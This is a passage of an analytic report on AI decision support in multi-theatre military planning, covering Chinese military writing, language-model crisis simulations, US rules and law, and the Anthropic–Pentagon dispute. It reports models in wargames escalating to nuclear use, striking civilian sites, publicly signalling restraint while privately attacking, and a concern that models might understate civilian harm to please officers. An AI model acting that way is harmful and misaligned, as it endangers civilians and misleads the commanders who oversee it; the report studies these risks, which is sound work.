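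In the model, better warning would calm the pair with c = 0.4 if it reduced reactions within each theatre from 0.7 to 0.5. But those numbers include both sides' reactions, so the result also depends on the officers and software of the rival, which for the United States is most importantly China.

### What Chinese writers say about AI, command and escalation

China's official position is that people stay in command. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Articles stating that the human commander keeps final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI in general rose from 967 to 2,513, so most of the increase reflects growing interest in the subject. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility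 for war. Lim stresses that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to commit to in public, not what officers privately believe.

*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes a Chinese military debate in which writers expected commanders and AI to make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University treats human-machine collaboration as a way to decide better and faster than an enemy.

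Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. They found that most were about using AI to speed up strikes and supply, and they found little on escalation risks. They could not tell whether the writers lacked interest, whether the discussion takes place in classified journals, or whether the PLA leaves the subject to civilian experts. For many articles, they could see only a summary.

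Some Chinese military writing does address escalation. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed about 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory from 2023 and found that their writers acknowledged risks including unintended escalation and loss of human control. Scholars at a PLA university, quoted by Wang and colleagues, warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. But their concern was that the United States would decide to start a war, not that interactions between two sides' systems would lead to one.

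PLA Daily's assessment of Maven, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("US military uses Maven to advance its intelligent transformation", China Military Online, October 2026), describes how the system shortened the time from finding a target to striking it to minutes in the war with Iran. It also lists weaknesses: Maven identifies targets less accurately when an enemy uses jamming or decoys, it concentrates secret data in one place, its output can overload commanders in intense fighting, and allies' data laws hamper sharing. The list doesn't include escalation, but the article suggests that Chinese officers expect deception to work against Maven, and decoys meant to deceive it could also cause it to misread a crisis.

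Chinese officials and civilian scholars discuss the danger more openly. In March 2026 a spokesperson for China's Ministry of National Defense criticised giving AI too much influence over decisions about war (*人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*). The spokesperson was answering a question about American operations in Venezuela and Iran, so the criticism was partly a rebuke to a rival. In an interview by Yang (2026), *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that AI errors on a real battlefield could make international conflict worse, and called for red lines and better communication between major powers.

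Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, caution against copying those red lines from nuclear arms control. They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its properties and in how it affects security, and that a Cold War picture of two superpowers leaves out everyone else. Their second point applies directly to crises in several theatres, where the country that reacts may be neither the United States nor China.

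### What is known of Chinese decision support systems

Procurement records are the best public evidence. Lim summarises an article in Foreign Affairs by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military purchase requests and found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, submarine tracking and decision support. A request shows what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether the product works or which headquarters uses it. The Belfer Center reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

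Wang and colleagues found reports of Chinese units using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. They found only discussion of concepts, and no published results, on using AI to speed up command decisions. That makes an exchange at machine speed between American and Chinese headquarters look less likely in the near term, although results could have been kept secret, and the review ended in mid-2025.

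Bresnick and colleagues suggest that China's leaders may want decision support because they do not fully trust their own officers. Lim thinks using it for this reason could backfire. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most experienced generals, which left only Xi and one other member on the Central Military Commission. Frightened officers may overstate how ready their units are, and software that relies on their reports would reproduce the exaggeration. Systems that rely mainly on sensors would be less affected. New disciplinary rules warn units against fabricating training results, but Lim found no article in eight and a half years of PLA Daily that linked political pressure to misreport with the data that military AI needs.

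If Lim is right, the error could matter most when American forces are busy in another theatre. Satellites might give Beijing an accurate count of the ships that had left the Pacific, while its own commands' reports overstated Chinese forces' readiness. Software that compared the two would make an attack look more promising than it was. An experienced general might doubt the readiness figures, but several of those best placed to do so have gone.

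## What simulations with language models show

A language model might recommend a dangerous move even when its data is accurate. Planning tools such as Thunderforge use these models to draft and compare courses of action, so researchers have tested models in simulated crises, as a country's leader or as an adviser, and recorded their choices. The models escalate in most published games, but how much depends heavily on the prompt's wording, the game's rules and how the researchers count the results.

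### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers reused. Eight fictional countries, all run by copies of one language model, dealt with each other for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences, and the description went into the next day's prompts. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each simulation ten times.

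All five models escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even from the neutral start. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. Rivera and colleagues did not consider GPT-4-Base representative of the models that companies release. They also warned that their prompts probably influenced the results.

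In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) goes further, describing the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the people. The comparison matters because a game's rules can push every player towards escalation. If models escalate more than people under the same pressure, the rules alone can't explain the difference.

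### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has published the most detailed of these experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

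Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own judgement and the opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next move and stated its confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could promise restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

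The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, wider nuclear attacks 575 and 725, and threats to destroy cities 850 and 950.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne counts as use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

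In *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London writes that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common" than threatening to, but also that 95% of games saw tactical use. Both statements can be true because the first is about individual players and the second is about games, which count if either player crosses the threshold. The figure for games is therefore higher than for any one model. Claude crossed the threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, while all three made nuclear signals in at least 93%.

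A second problem is that threats against cities score 850 or 950 on the scale, so a player who only made such a threat also passed 450 and appears in the table as having used a weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that had limited effect under the rules because neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If each came in a separate game with no real strike, the share of games with actual nuclear use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81%. The number of deliberate strikes could be lower still, because an accident could turn a threat into an attack.

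Even so, nuclear moves were a small part of play. Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above that left the opponent a later turn in which to respond. Adding every move on the final turn of every game, which would certainly be too many, gives 70 of 658 moves, or about 11%. The average game had about 31 moves. If each had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, the chance of at least one in a game would be

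1 − 0.9³¹ = 96%.

Models can produce a headline figure of 95% of simulated games crossing the nuclear threshold even if they stay below it in nine out of ten decisions, because each game involves many decisions. This is not very reassuring, since a staff in a long crisis would also consult its software many times.

### Why no model gave way

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did in 45 moves (6.9%). Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

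The rules offer a simpler explanation. Whichever side took the more escalatory action in a turn gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession was therefore almost certain to lose territory. The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario the models read that they would lose their allies if they backed down, and in another that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the real Cuban missile crisis both governments made concessions, and both were better off than if they had gone to war. Payne's game had no way to reward such a bargain, so it can't show whether the models would have found one.

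Threats rarely made opponents de-escalate either, though the figures vary. Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) puts the rate at 25% after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level moves, including mere signals. For moves at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In games without one, it usually held back, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight. The median of its highest move per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. In one case it reasoned that it had to risk a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would show its usual restraint just before a devastating nuclear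 attack. Military staff whose software predicts a rival's next move from its past behaviour could be misled in the same way.

The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of them about national survival. GPT-5.2 also kept to some limits. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action and an accident raised it to the top of the scale. In one case it had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence reported that the enemy was about to strike first.

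### Models as advisers

Military staffs are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a country. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models as advisers, using 151 scenarios about nuclear policy that experts had written, half of them about escalation. The models had to recommend a course of action for a real country. Changing the country and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge.

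In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's 95%, because they count single answers instead of whole games and because no answer won territory.

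The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. This means that two headquarters could put the same question to the same model and get different advice. When answers split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Four-to-one splits made up 24% of prompts and more divided ones 33%, so the chance that two answers to the same prompt disagree is at least

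0.24 × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.6 = 29%.

Shuffling the order of the options each time probably caused some of the disagreement. But officers in Europe and the Pacific are also unlikely to phrase a question identically. If their commands use the same model, a difference between their plans may reflect chance rather than a real difference between the theatres.

The models' choices also depended on the country named in the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was the country deciding, although the scenario was otherwise the same. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two tests measured different things, since only the later one measured nuclear options separately. The models may also be right to treat countries differently,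 because countries' strategies differ, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check against. The differences are still a reason for care when planners use a model to play the enemy.

Small changes in wording had less consistent effects. Saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models that varied only the prompt's language. In the game, two fictional countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons, which win the game immediately if used. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English. Allied headquarters that work in their own languages could therefore receive different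 advice about the same crisis.

### Making models escalate less

Wording can make a model more cautious as well as more aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this in the game that Rivera and colleagues had built, starting from its neutral scenario. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and ran ten simulations for each change.

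Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to balance goals against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

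Telling the model what researchers know about escalation had little effect. Instructing it to work through ways to de-escalate more than halved the escalation score, cut violent actions by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear attacks. The fall to zero is encouraging, but the ten original simulations included only about six nuclear attacks. The countries still escalated to some extent with this instruction, and their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

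Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that much of the escalation in the earlier game was not a fixed property of language models. However, they tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always looks for a way to de-escalate might give up something a commander needs to defend. GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's games without deadlines illustrate this risk, although the scoring favoured the side that escalated more.

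If adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words can halve escalation, an officer who shortens the prompt in a hurry could undo the benefit without noticing. A headquarters could build the added words into its software, but it would have to retest their effect after every change of model. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more predictable. It also made Mistral's answers less aggressive, but a model whose most likely answer was to attack would recommend attacking more consistently.

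### Civilian targets in three regions

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the same game to study targets instead of overall escalation. Six fictional countries fought an air conflict for 14 turns, with three actions per turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and changed only the region.

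The list of 30 actions included strikes on military targets, on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on "dual-use" sites such as ports and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian site | Civilian sites struck per simulation | Dual-use sites struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
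| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries with three actions a turn could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so strikes on civilian sites made up at most about 1.4% of that maximum, even for Llama. That is still serious, because a low average does not offset a deliberate attack on a hospital full of patients. Strikes on dual-use sites are harder to judge. They may be lawful if the site is a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, but the game did not include enough detail to decide.

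The models also chose more harmful targets as the fighting went on. Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target a typical death toll based on past attacks. The average toll for the targets the models struck rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These are rough values for comparing models and can't predict real casualties. But the trend suggests that a test limited to the opening of a crisis could make a model look safer than it is.

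Region made no clear difference to strikes on civilian sites, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini 2.5 chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. Llama 3.1 chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant regional difference. These figures are uncertain because there were only ten simulations per model and region, and a further test found no evidence that the effect of region varied between models. Still, a commander responsible for several theatres would want to know if a tool proposed striking power plants more readily in one of them for no military reason.

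Drinkall accepts that the menu of actions probably influenced the results, since half of the options were attacks. Real planning software need not offer refugee camps as targets. A ban on listed sites would stop the most obvious violations if the records were accurate, but it would not settle which bridges or power plants are lawful targets. Drinkall also did not give the same game to people, so nobody can tell whether officers would have chosen fewer dual-use targets.

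### When AI decides who wins

Automated wargames can also use a language model to decide whether each move succeeds, and these rulings help determine which plan looks best. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how stable such rulings are, using 378 player actions from nine games. The exercise was about an AI security incident, not a war, but its method of judging comes from military wargames.

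In these games, a player states an action's chance of success, the judge turns it into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the judge. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was free to set its own target, set it at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

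Epstein then had the same AI judge the same actions again. When the AI could only adjust the rulebook's number, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed. When it set the number itself, 14% to 16% did. Switching to another company's AI changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same one. The AI's freedom to set the number therefore affected outcomes more than the choice of AI did.

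Averages can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled out. A staff whose plan depended on one of those 40 outcomes would still be affected. Suppose a plan works only if five separate rulings go its way, and each has a 15% chance of changing in a repeat run. The chance that at least one changes is 56%, compared with 14% if each ruling has a 3% chance of changing.

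The judges' answers gave no useful warning that their rulings could change. The judges could answer "not sure", but none of the panel's 1,511 rulings fell below the confidence level that counted as unsure, and wide disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would change. Epstein had no correct answers to compare with, so the experiment measures only consistency. Consistency does not show that a ruling is correct, since a rulebook gives the same ruling every time even when that ruling is wrong. A staff can at least run the judge twice and count how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One of the exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed whenever a judge was rerun.

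### From a simulated leader to a real staff

When a model only advises, officers may reject a nuclear threat that a simulated president would have made. Rivera and colleagues thought advising was the more likely and safer use, but warned that people might rely on the advice and carry out proposals with little thought. Their simulation can't test this because it had no human participants.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares people's choices with those of models in simulated crises, including one over Taiwan, but the people and the models chose separately. None of these experiments put officers and a model on one team, so they can't show whether the combination would be more cautious than either alone. The experiments on automation bias gave people advice, but the task was to identify aircraft, so the error rates can't be meaningfully multiplied by a model's rate of nuclear threats.

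Another difficulty with simulations is that a model may treat a crisis as a game because the prompt resembles one. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this by not telling the models that they were in a simulation. Telling them also changes their behaviour. In the tests for *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused to discuss a nuclear launch when asked directly, but continued when the prompt called it a move in an academic game. A headquarters might meet either response, and a model that refused to answer in the middle of a crisis would cause its own problems.

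The percentages will also date quickly. Companies have since released newer models than those in Payne's games or the benchmark, and armed forces may use versions with different training and instructions. The dependence on wording is likely to last longer, since it appears in models from 2023 to 2026, in both long games and single questions. The simulations are therefore a good reason to test a model with the exact prompts and settings that a headquarters will use, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it would recommend escalation there.

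The largest gap for commanders with several theatres is that none of these experiments has two theatres active at once and drawing on the same forces. There appears to be no published test of a language model under those conditions. Keay's simulated war of 2035 comes closest, but it did not test advice to a commander. In Rivera and colleagues' game, fighting could spread among eight countries, but each action was aimed at a whole country, so a model could not move a carrier from one region to another. Drinkall covered three regions but never put any two of them in the same war.

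In one of Payne's scenarios, other theatres appear only in a warning that weakness would "embolden similar challenges across multiple theaters". This gives a model a reason to escalate, but it doesn't have to defend a second front or ration interceptors. A more direct test would give a model the same Pacific crisis twice, once with the Middle East quiet and once with a war there using up the shared interceptors. If its advice stayed the same, it would be failing to account for the shortage. If it recommended earlier or heavier strikes to make up for the missing defences, the war in the Middle East would have made escalation in the Pacific more likely.

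## What rules and tests require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, would not require such a test, because it applies to weapons and not to software that gives advice. The directive dates from 2012, and its current version from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It does not mean that a person must approve every shot. A ship's crew may use their judgement once, by switching on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, since nobody could approve each shot in time. A strike on a building in a city would call for much more judgement. The vague wording lets one rule cover both cases but makes it hard to say when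 someone has broken the rule.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that the directive leaves a gap because it covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. The directive therefore applies to a weapon that finds possible targets and shows them to its operator, but not to Maven when it does the same, because Maven does not fire anything. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

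In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026) ("Death by a thousand cuts"), which relays a Washington Post report. Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Trump also told the armed forces that June to adopt AI faster. The update may therefore loosen the rules instead of extending them to advice.

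### Should the directive cover advice?

In a memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose further requirements. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The software would have to keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review it. They also call for more research on reliability, common standards for buying these systems, and training for both commanders and operators.

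The Pentagon says commanders already make every decision, as it promised they would when it launched Agent Network. That may well be true of the final approval, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software has shaped the choice before the commander sees it. They also warn that a model might produce the answers officers want, for example by understating civilian harm that would complicate the mission. A commander could then freely approve a strike on the basis of bad information.

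Reviewing every target at each stage would take a lot of staff time. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first phase of the war with Iran. Five-minute reviews at each of six stages would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If a careful review took an hour, the work would require about 255 people. That would undo much of the staff savings that make Maven attractive, although the Pentagon could reserve the longer review for targets near civilians.

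### What the law asks of a commander

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether or not software recommended it. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). These duties fall on people, so a commander can't pass them to a program.

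Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on hindsight. Relying on a machine is therefore no more unlawful in itself than relying on an analyst. Much depends on whether the commander had good reason to think the tool worked for this kind of target in this theatre, whether any evidence contradicted it, and whether there was time to check. An officer who knew that a detector often failed in deserts would struggle to defend a desert strike based on that detector alone.

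It is harder to judge whether a check is "feasible" when theatres share the means of carrying it out. Suppose a new satellite image would show whether a building is a school, but the satellite is busy over the Baltic for another command. Taking the image is possible, but the other theatre would lose some coverage, and the law has no formula for weighing that loss against the need for the image. If the strike can wait for the next pass, waiting is usually feasible. A shared platform may also raise the standard that commanders have to meet, because it is harder to argue that a warning was unavailable if it was in a database their staff could open.

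A legal review takes place before a force starts to use a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. American policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific target.

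These questions suit a bomb better than a planning tool, and it is disputed whether advisory software counts as a means or method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat it as one, which would make a review mandatory. A useful review would need to establish which tasks and theatres the software is for, how often it mistakes civilian sites for military ones in those theatres, and what it shows the operator about the age and reliability of its data. It would also need to check that investigators could later reconstruct how the software arrived at a recommended target. Reviewers would need to repeat the work after a change of model, since the earlier results might no longer hold.

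At a July hearing about Anthropic's models, government lawyers argued that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They meant this as a reason to distrust one supplier, but the argument applies to every large model a headquarters might use.

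### The defence bill and nuclear decisions

Congress may settle some of this by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that people be able to supervise the systems, intervene or shut them down, and take manual control if something failed. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a register of failures and near misses.

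The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would have them checked by the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Several of the requirements, such as a way to stop the system, make more sense for a drone than for a list of recommendations. For decision support, the most valuable requirement is probably the one to record how the system selected targets. In the Minab case, such a record could have shown investigators how a school went from an old database entry to the first day's target list.

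The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons. It would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Software could therefore still recommend targets for a nuclear strike to the president, who would make the decision. The ban would also not cover a conventional strike on a radar that serves nuclear forces, although such a strike could start a nuclear crisis.

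Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate the final bill, whose future was uncertain. Most of the AI text comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress drops the provisions from this year's bill, they have a good chance of returning in the next one.

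### International texts

United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members work by consensus, so one objection can block a text. In September, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours removing provisions from a draft on the last day of a session, according to RTVI. One provision would have required a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike, and others would have required the systems to work predictably and reliably. The Post's account of the closed talks rests on three people familiar with them, and neither government answered its questions.

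Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, then proposed negotiations on a binding agreement at a conference in November, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. Members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

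A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 mentions decision support. It asks states to test their systems, train the people who use them and take steps such as legal reviews, but nobody can enforce it.

| Text | Who agreed | What they agreed to | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 other states, but not China or Russia | Voluntary steps on testing, training and law | Yes |
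| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No, only the decision |
| UN General Assembly committee resolution, October 2026 | 163 states | A call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons | No |
| Weapons convention mandate, November 2026 | Members of the convention, including the United States, Russia and China | Two more years of work, with the legal status left open | No |

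A commander's obligation to check a machine's recommendation comes from the general duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, not from any of these texts. How much checking is required therefore depends on what "feasible" means.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract. Anthropic, whose Claude models Maven used, was negotiating a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces use a tool they have bought.

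Both positions have merit. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and officers need to know that a tool will work when they depend on it. But "lawful" is a loose limit while the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled and the Pentagon is rewriting its own directive. A company may also know better than its customer where its model fails.

On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted the Washington Post describing the model as "deeply embedded in the military's systems".

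The Pentagon had relied on two laws for its supply chain designation of Anthropic, and the courts split over them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She upheld four of Anthropic's five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models on national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

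On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The difference lies partly in the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The Washington court therefore did not need to find hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it accepted evidence of two problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that the model declined to answer, and the company had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to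 cooperate during an operation. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The restrictions under the second law remain in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

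Neither of Anthropic's two stated limits would stop a model from recommending targets to a person. The Post reported that American forces used the company's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If he is right, the dispute is directly about decision support. But accounts of the court cases mention only the two limits.

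### Several theatres, one supplier

The dispute showed that commands sharing a platform can all lose the same model over a contract disagreement in Washington, even while one of them is fighting. The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September, about seven months after the designation, to stop using Anthropic's products, which suggests the model was hard to replace.

A new model also needs new tests. Transportation Command still uses about half of the 33 apps that its specialists built during the war. If all the apps still in use depended on one model and each took a day to retest, one team would need more than three working weeks. Other commands would be retesting their own apps at the same time, perhaps with the same few experts.

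A command could keep a second company's model ready and test it regularly, which costs money but shortens the gap when the main model is unavailable. Giving each theatre a different main model would make shared errors less likely, but two staffs might then get different advice only because their suppliers differ. Neither arrangement helps if Maven fails, since every command uses it.

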